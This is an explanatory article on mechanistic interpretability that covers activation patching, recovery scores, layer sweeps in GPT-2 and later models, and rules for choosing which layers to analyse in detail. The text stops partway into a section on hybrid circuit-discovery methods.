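# Two-stage interpretability pipelines: locating layers by activation patching, then analysing them in detail

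## What a two-stage interpretability pipeline is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network contribute to a given behaviour and what each of them does. A language model has far too many parts for anyone to examine them all closely, so many studies use a two-stage pipeline. In the coarse stage, a researcher runs a quick causal search over large pieces of the network, usually whole layers, to find which ones the behaviour depends on. The fine stage is a slower analysis of the smaller structures inside the few layers identified by the search.

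### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a competent model should give a high probability to "Paris".

Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total which the model keeps at every token position and which each layer updates. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, mixes information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; some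 authors write "feed-forward network") works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of neuron activations, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + h^{l}_{\text{attn}} + h^{l}_{\text{ffn}}$$

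Here $x^{l}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and the other two terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The attention term is a sum over heads. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token and converts the logits into probabilities.

Because every block adds its output to the stream, a researcher can treat the output of a layer, a block or a single head as a separate quantity and replace it with another value. Any part whose output can be replaced this way counts as a component. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of the literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, or 1,200.

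### Activation patching

An activation is the value that a component takes on a particular input. Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and measuring the change in output. Some papers call the same technique causal tracing or interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs, which look like this for the question about France:

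1. In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of France is". The researcher saves the activations and notes the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matched prompt that should not produce the answer, such as "The capital of Italy is". The probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved clean value. Everything downstream of the patch then runs as normal.

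If the model answers "Paris" again in the third run, the patched activation carried information that the model uses to produce that answer. The researcher then repeats the third run for each remaining component on the list.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the search can find. The two prompts above use the same language and grammar, and both ask for a capital, so patching between them traces only what depends on the country. Components that represent "this is about a capital city" have similar activations in both runs and will score near zero, even if the model needs them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with a prompt about the Colosseum. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" traces the landmark, while changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" traces which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves.

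Patching can be done in two directions. The three runs above describe denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run and shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run and shows which activations the behaviour needs. The two can give quite different results, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with a toy circuit in which components A and B both feed a component C. If C needs both A and B, denoising either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so a denoising search finds only C. Noising finds all three, because corrupting any one of them breaks the result. If C needs only one of A and B, noising either one alone does nothing because the other still supplies the signal, so noising finds only C, while denoising finds all three. Real transformers contain both arrangements, since some heads depend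 on earlier heads and some are redundant and can stand in for one another.

### The recovery score

To compare layers, a researcher needs one number for each. The usual choice for denoising is the share of the lost performance that the patch brings back:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of the correct token in the run that the subscript names. In a made-up example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt and 0.05 on the corrupted one, and patching layer 9 at the position of the country's name raises the corrupted prompt's probability to 0.50. Then R = (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60, so the patch recovers 60% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the probability, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean value. The score is negative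 when the patch lowers the probability below its corrupted value.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) call the fraction's numerator the indirect effect and its denominator the total effect. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, they measured an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The strongest early state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. The ratio of these averages is about 0.47, so restoring one vector at one position recovered nearly half of what the corruption had removed.

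A high score for a patch to the residual stream shows that the information is present at that depth and that later layers use it, but not that the layer produced it. The stream at layer 15 already contains whatever layers 0 to 14 added, so a patch there restores their contributions too. For example, if the researcher patches the stream at the country's position before the first layer, the patch simply turns "Italy" back into "France", and R is 1 although no layer has computed anything yet. The scores of successive layers overlap for the same reason, so they need not add up to 1.

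### The procedure in four steps

With patching and a score in hand, the whole design fits into four steps.

1. Score the layers. The researcher starts with a model, a set of clean and corrupted prompt pairs, and a measure of performance such as the probability of "Paris". Patching each layer in turn yields one score per layer.
2. Select some of them. The input is the list of scores plus a rule for choosing, which can be as simple as taking the highest. The output is a short list of layers.
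3. Analyse their insides. The researcher records activations within the listed layers and works out which heads, neurons or directions matter and what they do. The output is a hypothesis about the mechanism.
4. Test the result. The researcher intervenes on the components that the hypothesis names, and on those it leaves out, and checks whether the model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. The output is a measured verdict, and a poor one sends the researcher back to an earlier step.

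Heimersheim and Nanda draw a similar distinction between exploratory patching, which alters components one at a time to generate hypotheses, and confirmatory patching, which alters many components at once to test a hypothesis. The pipeline's first step is exploratory and its last is confirmatory.

The hypothesis that comes out of the analysis is often a circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them, and a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They test a circuit by "knocking out" every node outside it, replacing each node's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. The more closely the circuit's behaviour then matches the full model's, the more faithful it is. In GPT-2 small, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads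 for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some pipelines stop earlier, at a list of important heads.

The selection stage passes only the names of a few layers to the analysis stage. An analyst who misreads an attention head can re-examine it, but will not examine a layer that selection left out unless the test shows that something is missing. This risk is mild when a behaviour depends on a few layers and serious when it depends on a circuit distributed across many.

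### Why researchers divide the work

The obvious reason for working in two stages is to save compute. Patching needs a separate forward pass for each intervention, so, as Zhang and colleagues note, the compute required grows in proportion to the number of components tested. Even a sweep over layers can take more compute than researchers want to use. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports patching only every fifth layer plus the second-to-last for this reason. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components, such as the residual stream, then moving to finer ones.

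Human time may be the tighter limit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) estimated that understanding the circuits its method produced took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Part of the difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars (Bereska and Gavves, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, 2024). A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons and so store them in overlapping combinations. Researchers therefore have to disentangle a layer's contents before interpreting them, which is a good reason to analyse only a few layers.

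Even if a researcher had unlimited compute and could patch every head and neuron, the result would be a table of effect sizes, which do not show what each component computes. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a variant of patching that isolates a head's direct influence on the output. They found three heads whose removal sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer). Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, had a large effect in the opposite direction. These measurements gave the size and direction of each head's effect, but further analysis was needed to explain how the head produced it.

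To learn what the three helpful heads did, the team looked at where they attended and found an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. This suggested that the heads were copying the name, so the team multiplied the internal vectors of many names by each head's weights and counted how often the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two harmful heads performed nearly the same operation with the sign reversed, lowering the score of whichever name they attended to.

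Layer 10 holds one head of each kind. Patching the whole layer would combine their opposing effects into one score, which could be modest even though two of the most influential heads in the circuit are in that layer. The fine stage can therefore change the coarse stage's account of what a layer is doing, as well as add detail to it.

### Where the design came from

Causal mediation analysis was used in statistics before it was applied to language models. It estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the textbook case, a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin, which is the intermediate variable, has its own effect on their health. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

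They studied gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To find out how much of that change passed through a given neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set the neuron to the value it would have had for the man. This is activation patching, though they didn't call it that. They also measured the effects of GPT-2 small's attention heads, both individually and a whole layer at a time, using sentences that required the model to resolve a pronoun. By both measures, the effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and changing 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them.

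A layer-first search relies on that kind of concentration. The effect was not always so concentrated, even in the same study. When the team replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in the neurons of GPT-2 medium spread much more evenly over the layers.

Two lines of work from 2022 shaped the current design. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to MLP blocks in the middle layers, then tested the finding by editing the weights of a single such block to change individual facts. Wang and colleagues alternated between locating components and analysing them. They worked backwards from the output, using patching to find the heads that influenced the ones they already understood, then studied the new heads' attention patterns and designed experiments for them before taking another step back. They searched for heads directly instead of first narrowing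 the search by layer, but they also separated finding a component from explaining it. The label "Locate-then-Analyze" is more recent. It appears in Pan's February 2026 preprint, *The Quantum Sieve Tracer*, which uses causal tracing to choose one layer and then studies the attention heads inside it.

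## The first stage: finding influential layers by patching

The first stage produces a profile, a curve that gives each layer a score. Computing the profile takes little more than a loop over the layers, but interpreting it is harder because part of its shape comes from the transformer architecture and would look much the same for any behaviour the researcher studied.

### Running a layer sweep

A sweep starts with pairs of prompts, which should differ in only one respect. Northeastern University's *Week 5* course notes on causal localisation recommend keeping the syntax identical and making sure that the changed variable is what changes the answer. "France" and "Germany" make a good pair, but replacing "Germany" with "the United States of America" would make the second prompt longer, so the researcher could no longer match each token position across the two runs. Running both prompts before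 patching is also useful, because if the model gives the same answer to both, there is no difference in answers for patching to restore.

Next the researcher picks a site, the place in each layer where the swap happens. This is usually the residual stream, the attention block's output or the MLP block's output. Here "layer output" means only what a block in that layer adds, though it sometimes refers in papers to the residual stream as it leaves the layer, which also includes everything earlier layers added.

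Researchers must also choose which token position to patch. In "The capital of France is", the natural choices are "France", where the two prompts differ, and "is", the final token, from which the model predicts the next word. Some sweeps patch every position. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small at 12 layers and 15 token positions, for a total of 180 patched runs per pair of prompts.

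With those choices made, the researcher repeats the patched run once for each layer and computes the recovery score R each time.

The last step before plotting is to average over pairs, and a pair with a small gap between its clean and corrupted probabilities can distort the result. Suppose the gap is 0.80 in one pair and 0.02 in another, and a patch raises the probability by 0.40 and 0.04 respectively. The recovery scores are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, which would suggest that the patch more than restored the clean probability. Dividing the total restored probability by the total gap gives 0.44 / 0.82 = 0.54, which is a fairer summary. Researchers who want to average the individual scores should first drop the pairs with tiny gaps.

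### Why the site matters

If the researcher patches the residual stream at every position at once, every layer gets the same score, so this can't identify which layers matter most.

Let $X^{l}$ stand for the whole stream as it enters layer $l$, that is, the vectors at all $T$ token positions:

$$X^{l} = (x^{l}_{1}, x^{l}_{2}, \dots, x^{l}_{T})$$

Layer $l$ computes $X^{l+1}$ from $X^{l}$ and from nothing else apart from its own fixed weights. The next layer does the same with $X^{l+1}$, and so on to the output. Later layers have no other route back to the prompt. The probability of the correct token is therefore some function $F_l$ of the stream at that depth:

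$$P = F_l(X^{l})$$

Patching every position replaces $X^{l}_{\text{corrupted}}$ with $X^{l}_{\text{clean}}$, so

$$P_{\text{restored}} = F_l(X^{l}_{\text{clean}}) = P_{\text{clean}}$$

and the recovery score becomes

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}} = 1$$

The argument holds for every $l$, so the profile is a flat line at 1. The researcher has replaced the corrupted run with the clean one partway through. Leaving out the positions before the first changed token gives the same result, because a token in these models can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so those positions already hold identical values in both runs.

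This can still be useful as a check on the code. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched the output of the final block of Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer language model, at the one position from which the model reads its answer. Recovery was necessarily 1.000 for every training seed, so the paper used the result only to confirm that the patching worked. Patching the block before it was informative because the final block could still read corrupted values at other positions. Recovery there was nearly complete.

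An unexpectedly flat profile can be a sign of an error. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found recovery above 1 at every layer of a StableLM model and traced it to a bug. The model's code stored its layers in a different place from the other models' code, so the patch inserted values from near the end of the network at every depth. A single score slightly above 1 is less worrying, because a patch at one position can overshoot.

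Patching the output of a block does not have this problem, even at every position. If the researcher restores only the MLP output of layer $l$, the stream that leaves the layer is

$$x^{l+1}_{\text{patched}} = x^{l}_{\text{corrupted}} + h^{l}_{\text{attn, corrupted}} + h^{l}_{\text{ffn, clean}}$$

The first two terms are still corrupted, so how much of the answer is recovered depends on how much this one MLP block contributes, which can vary from layer to layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) relied on this variation when it patched attention and MLP outputs across all 34 token positions of its prompts at once. Patching the residual stream at every position would have given the same result at every layer.

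### Rises, falls and peaks

When the stream is patched at a single position, R varies across layers, but the architecture still fixes its value at both ends. Before the first layer, the vector at "is" is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching it changes nothing and R is 0. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from that position alone, so R is 1. At "France", R starts at 1 because the patch restores the clean word, and ends at 0 because the prediction doesn't depend on that position after the last layer.

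| What the researcher patches | R before the first layer | R after the last layer | Usual profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream at all positions | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| Stream at the final token | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| Stream at the only changed token | 1 | 0 | Falls |
| Attention or MLP output of one layer | Not applicable | Not applicable | Can peak at any depth |

The curves need not be smooth or strictly monotonic between their endpoints, but their general direction is expected. A researcher can use them to find the depth at which the change happens.

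*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a falling profile for corrupted prompts that swapped the names in the original input. Restoring the stream at the name tokens recovered 0.93 of the lost margin at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15. The score then dropped to 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about 0 at layer 24, so the rest of the model had read most of the information it used from the name tokens between layers 15 and 20. Patching the marker, name and description tokens together recovered at least 0.86 at every layer. This profile is close to the flat line from the derivation for the same reason, which is that the patched tokens together held nearly everything that differed between the two runs.

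For the rising case, *Temporal Preference Concepts* averaged over 160 prompt pairs and found that recovery at the final token climbed from below 10% to about 80% between layers 20 and 27. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, found a more abrupt rise at layer 20, where mean recovery at the final token went from 0.09 to 0.55. The paper therefore located the read-out at that layer and then patched its individual heads.

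When the patching effect rises through the layers, the layer where it peaks is much less informative than the layers where it rises fastest. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patched the last-token residual stream from a small-talk prompt into a run that asked for the weather in Tokyo. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the average effect on the original top token's logit grew from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, the final layer, with no local maximum in between. Two other models also had their largest effect at the final layer. The paper did not treat the maximum as the location of a mechanism. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of positive and negative sentiment, recorded the layer with the largest effect for each prompt, and this kind of summary needs the same care. If every token position were patched, all layers would have the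 same effect, and any difference between them would come from rounding error.

A peak in a sweep over MLP outputs can show where the model computes a result, while a steep rise in a sweep over the residual stream can show where that result reaches a particular token. Suppose the MLP block in layer 3 looks up the capital while processing "France", and an attention head in layer 8 later copies the result to "is". A sweep over MLP outputs at "France" would peak at layer 3. A sweep over the residual stream at "is" would stay near 0 until layer 8 and then jump. Both curves would be correct, but a researcher with only the second curve would analyse layer 8 in detail and learn how the model moves the answer without learning where it found it.

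These templates fit best when the prompts differ at a single token. If they differ at several, restoring one can leave the model with a contradictory mixture of the two prompts. *From Correlation to Cause* used the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John". Recovery at the position of the correct name was positive throughout the network, and the final position became important only by layers 10 and 11. Recovery at the position of the other name was strongly negative in the early layers, but this effect faded by the middle of the network. The paper attributes this to heads that suppress the repeated name.

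### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues did much to popularise the layer sweep, which they used to study where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown"), rather than by using a matched corrupted prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings, and they used ten noise samples for each text. On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored the clean stream at one token and one layer at a time.

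Two regions stood out. One was in the last layers at the final token, which the team called unsurprising, as the fixed end of the curve would suggest. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, with its maximum at layer 15. If only one token had been changed, the profile should start at 1 and fall. It probably peaks in the middle instead because a subject usually has several tokens and the noise changed all of them. Before the first layer, restoring the last token brings back only "Needle". By the middle of the network, attention has gathered the rest of the name at that position, and the information has not yet moved to the final token.

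The residual stream contains the outputs of both MLP and attention blocks, so the team next tried to separate their effects. Restoring the output of a single block had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time and plotted each result at the middle of the window. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP outputs was centred on layer 17 and had an average effect of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% of the total effect. Attention outputs at the same token had an effect of only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last word of the prompt, where restoring a window centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%.

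A point at layer 17 on that plot represents layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network, so it is evidence for the band as a whole and gives no reason to single out layer 17.

Another experiment gave evidence for the role of the MLP blocks without using windows. The team restored the stream at a given layer as before, but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such change. This suggests that the early states had their effect largely through the later MLP blocks. The team proposed that middle MLP blocks retrieve properties of a subject and that attention in higher layers carries them to the end of the prompt.

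The most influential location varies considerably between texts, which the averages don't show. In any one text, some window of MLP layers typically came close to restoring the original prediction, reaching 23.6% on average. The best fixed window and position reached only 15.0%. Part of that difference comes from picking the best spot after seeing the results, but part reflects real variation between texts. The last token of the name was usually decisive, but for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows".

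Meng and colleagues varied the set-up but kept the basic method of adding noise and measuring probability. The pattern persisted when they also corrupted the token after the subject, and it appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Other noise distributions gave smaller but still visible effects. Much weaker noise left too small a gap to measure.

### How patching choices change the result

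Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment in GPT-2 XL to compare noise with token replacement, in which the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence with a different subject. They used 145 pairs of facts, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of".

With noise and a window of five layers, they saw a clear peak around layer 16. With token replacement, it was no longer salient. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high. The located layers had not moved to some other part of the network. The evidence for singling them out had become much weaker, and a researcher who began with token replacement would have had little reason to choose layer 16 over its neighbours. (Both methods gave high scores in the first three layers, but the first MLP block of GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task, so Zhang and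 Nanda disregarded them.)

They suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the correct name to the output. After token replacement, those heads kept their attention pattern, but with the names switched. Under noise, their average attention to the correct name fell from 0.58 to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the other name. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention brought back the full effect after token replacement (a score of 1.04) but less than half after noise (0.49). This suggests that noise damages the mechanism that processes the information as well as removing the information itself.

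Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and noise does not always produce the sharper peak. When they tested addition and subtraction in GPT-J, token replacement produced a peak in MLP effects up to four times as sharp as noise did.

The located layers changed with the choice of word to corrupt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which name is repeated. With this token replacement, heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 passed the threshold for a positive effect. Replacing the first two names with random ones and leaving the second "John" alone gave 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The lists share only 9.9, and the layers shift from 5–9 to 9–10. These were sweeps over heads, but a layer sweep would face the same problem. Neither list is wrong, because the first corruption traces how the model works out which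 name to give, and the second traces the name itself.

The choice of metric also matters. Zhang and Nanda compared probability with the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. In the factual task with token replacement, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the middle subject tokens. The ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which tokens looked more important depended on the metric.

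The same patching runs can suggest that different layers are important, depending on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that blocks add to logits, but probability depends on logits exponentially, so an increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. In their sweep of GPT-2 medium, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produced a jump in probability, which levelled off after layer 18. The rank of the correct answer jumped earlier, around layer 15.

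Probability also cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted prompt left the correct name with a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability therefore missed head 11.10, which works against the correct name, while measuring the logit difference detected it. They recommend the logit difference for this reason. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of the wrong answer and so look helpful.

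Zhang and Nanda also patched each MLP layer separately, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of patching those layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the peak from joint patching was 1.40 times that of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer peak, at layer 15, was fairly weak. The difference may arise because a joint patch stops corrupted information from passing between the layers in the window, or because several layers together do work that none can do alone. The second would be a real finding about the model, but about the whole window rather than any one layer. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

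The well-known peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL thus came from a combination of choices that happened to favour a sharp peak. The experiment that held MLP outputs fixed is still evidence that those blocks play a role, but it is much weaker evidence that the role belongs to a narrow set of layers. A pipeline whose second stage analyses layers 15 to 17 relies on that narrower claim.

### A layer sweep from 2026

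More recent sweeps tend to use matched prompts and logits. For example, in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code beneath it. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python snippets. In the first snippet, the code and its description agreed. For the second, they changed a word in the description, such as "even" to "odd", and for the third they changed the code instead. Every change kept the token count the same in all four models they tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

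When the models were asked to predict the code's output, their accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on conflicting snippets than on matching ones, and many of the wrong answers followed the misleading description.

To trace the conflict inside the models, the team patched the residual stream at every layer and every token from the first changed one onward, treating neighbouring changed tokens as a single unit. They patched in both directions between the matching and conflicting snippets and calculated the recovery score from the logits of the two competing answers. They ignored positions that scored below 0.3. They also repeated the analysis without pairs whose logit gap was under 0.10, because small gaps produce inflated ratios.

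The median best score was 1.01 at the changed words, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the final token, around layers 23 to 26. Intermediate tokens that the team calls carriers, such as the "0" in a test for even numbers, had a median best score of 0.52 around layers 10 and 11. The median number of carriers across 720 runs was one. The pattern was similar in both patching directions and with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

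Much of this staging follows from the architecture. A patch that restores all the changed tokens near the first layer must score close to 1, and so must a patch to the final token near the last layer. Those two peaks are therefore weak evidence about how a model handles conflicting code. The carriers are more interesting because nothing guaranteed that any intermediate token would recover half of the difference, or that so few would. Their scores are somewhat inflated, though, because the team took the best layer for each token and counted only tokens above the threshold.

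The same approach worked when the models wrote unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns an expected value. The team patched the model just before it filled in that value. Carriers in the original prompt peaked around layers 8 to 10, and those in the model's partly written test around layers 11 to 13. The final token peaked at the last layer, as the derivation predicts.

Patching the residual stream does not show which attention heads or MLP blocks wrote the information. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore present the sites as places to look next, and suggest tracing the paths between them and disabling individual components to find out which ones the behaviour needs.

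## Choosing which layers to pass on

A layer sweep gives one score per layer, but the researcher still has to decide which layers to analyse in detail. Two researchers with the same scores can choose different layers if they use different selection rules. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) note in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that most work on finding circuits has improved the scores and then used a simple greedy rule to choose among them.

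### Five rules applied to one profile

The invented scores below represent a sweep over a 12-layer model in which the researcher patches the attention output at the final token, one layer at a time.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

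Five common rules give five different answers:

| Rule | Layers selected |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 6 |
| Steepest rise from the previous layer | 4 |
| Top three scores | 4, 5, 6 |
| Every score of at least 0.15 | 4, 5, 6, 9 |
| Smallest set that recovers at least 0.85 when patched together | 4, 6, 10 |

Passing on only the layer with the highest score is the simplest rule and leaves the least work for the fine stage. However, it would choose between layers 5 and 6 based on a small difference in score. In a sweep over the residual stream at the final token, it would usually pick a layer near the end of the network, whatever the behaviour being studied.

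The steepest-rise rule works better for those residual stream sweeps. In a sweep over attention outputs, it identifies only the start of the influential band, which is why it selects layer 4 here.

A top-k rule fixes the amount of work in advance, but it returns k layers even when every score is close to zero. A threshold can return any number of layers, including none, which would suggest that no single layer has much effect. But the threshold is usually arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.10 in this example would add layer 7, and raising it to 0.20 would remove layer 9. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds, as Abdelsalam and colleagues did, is an easy way to check whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

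Researchers also have to decide how to handle negative scores. Ranking a circuit's candidate edges by absolute score can let in too many that work against the correct answer, which makes the circuit less faithful. Nikankin and colleagues tried reserving a fixed share of places for the edges with the highest positive scores and filling the rest by absolute score. On validation data, this change alone brought the circuit closer to the full model in three of six combinations of model and task, and the share had to be tuned for each combination.

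The last rule in the table needs more information than the profile contains. Suppose patching layers 4 and 6 together recovers 0.58 of the gap. Adding layer 5 raises this only to 0.60, because layer 5 mostly repeats what layer 4 supplies. Adding layer 10 instead raises it to 0.90. In the corrupted run, layer 10 suppresses the correct answer, but there is almost nothing to suppress until layers 4 and 6 have been patched. Patching layer 10 alone therefore recovers only 0.02 of the gap, and a threshold low enough to include it would include every layer except layer 0.

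Rankings of individual components have similar problems in real models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) studied the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small and found that ranking heads by their usual patching effect places backup heads too low. Removing the part of the score that comes from interactions between heads made the ranking leave out heads that the name-copying heads depend on.

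### Choosing layers jointly

Patching sets of layers can reveal these interactions, but a model with L layers has $2^L$ possible sets. That is more than four billion for a 32-layer model, so researchers need a method that avoids testing every set.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, developed a method for choosing layers while studying how a model chooses between the context in its prompt and what it learned in training. Their prompts contain a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by a question about the capital of France. An instruction tells the model either to ignore the context and answer "Paris", or to use only the context and answer "London". The main experiments used a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer Meta model, that the team had fine-tuned on this task.

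To find where the model processes the instruction, the team paired prompts that differed only in that instruction. If the clean prompt told the model to ignore the context, they looked for a set of layers whose clean values would make the model answer "Paris" even though the corrupted prompt told it to answer "London". They patched only attention outputs at the last token, since attention is what brings information there from the rest of the prompt.

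They also needed to see what a patch did partway through the network. For this they used a read-out called the Token Identity Patchscope, which uses the model itself to turn the residual stream at any layer into probabilities for each token. The search then runs as follows:

1. Patch the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on, until "Paris" reaches a probability of 0.88 in the read-out at some layer. It need not be the last layer.
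2. Remove layers from the bottom of this range for as long as "Paris" still reaches 0.88 somewhere. The layers that remain are the base range.
3. Check the model's final output. If the probability of "Paris" exceeds that of "London" by at least 0.3, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the next layer after the patched ones where the read-out for "Paris" changes by more than 0.05. Add that layer to the patched set and return to step 3.

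Steps 3 and 4 are meant to catch layers like layer 10 in the invented profile, which suppress an answer that earlier layers supplied. Because the search adds or removes one layer at a time, the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of layers rather than doubling with each extra layer.

When the prompts differed in the instruction, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. These layers might have supplied the answer itself or only a signal about which source to use. The second explanation fits the read-out better, because the answer from the context remained improbable until after layer 24.

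The search for suppressing layers proved useful when the team changed the question instead. Both prompts now told the model to ignore the context, but they asked about different countries. When the team patched only the base range, the probability of the clean answer peaked between layers 17 and 23 and then fell. Patching layer 24 as well was enough to preserve the clean answer through to the output. The team's earlier experiment, which patched the residual stream directly, had shown no sign of the suppression at layer 24.

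Patching attention outputs from seven layers raised the clean answer's average probability to 86% in the read-out at layer 27. Patching the MLP outputs of every layer raised it to at most 54%. This supports the decision to search attention outputs, at least for the last token.

The search finds one sufficient set of layers, but there may be others. Minder and colleagues found that patching only layers after layer 23 could also switch the answer taken from the context. For some experiments, an earlier version of their paper reported slightly different layers, which they had found by hand. The search also trims the base range only at its ends, so a redundant layer in the middle, such as layer 5 in the invented profile, would remain.

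The team chose layer 16, the last layer in the base range for the instruction, for closer study. They looked for a single direction in the residual stream that encodes which source the model should use. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and set the value along that direction by hand. The fine-tuned model gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of examples, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction also worked on the original instruct model, which had not been fine-tuned on the task and scored 73%. The team found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

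This result is good evidence that layer 16 carries the signal, but not that the layer computes it.

### A loose filter followed by a strict search

A researcher can use a quick first stage to discard only the least promising components and leave the harder choices to a slower method. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on GPT-2 small and the "Mary and John" task in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They selected edges rather than layers, but the same problem arises when a coarse stage filters layers.

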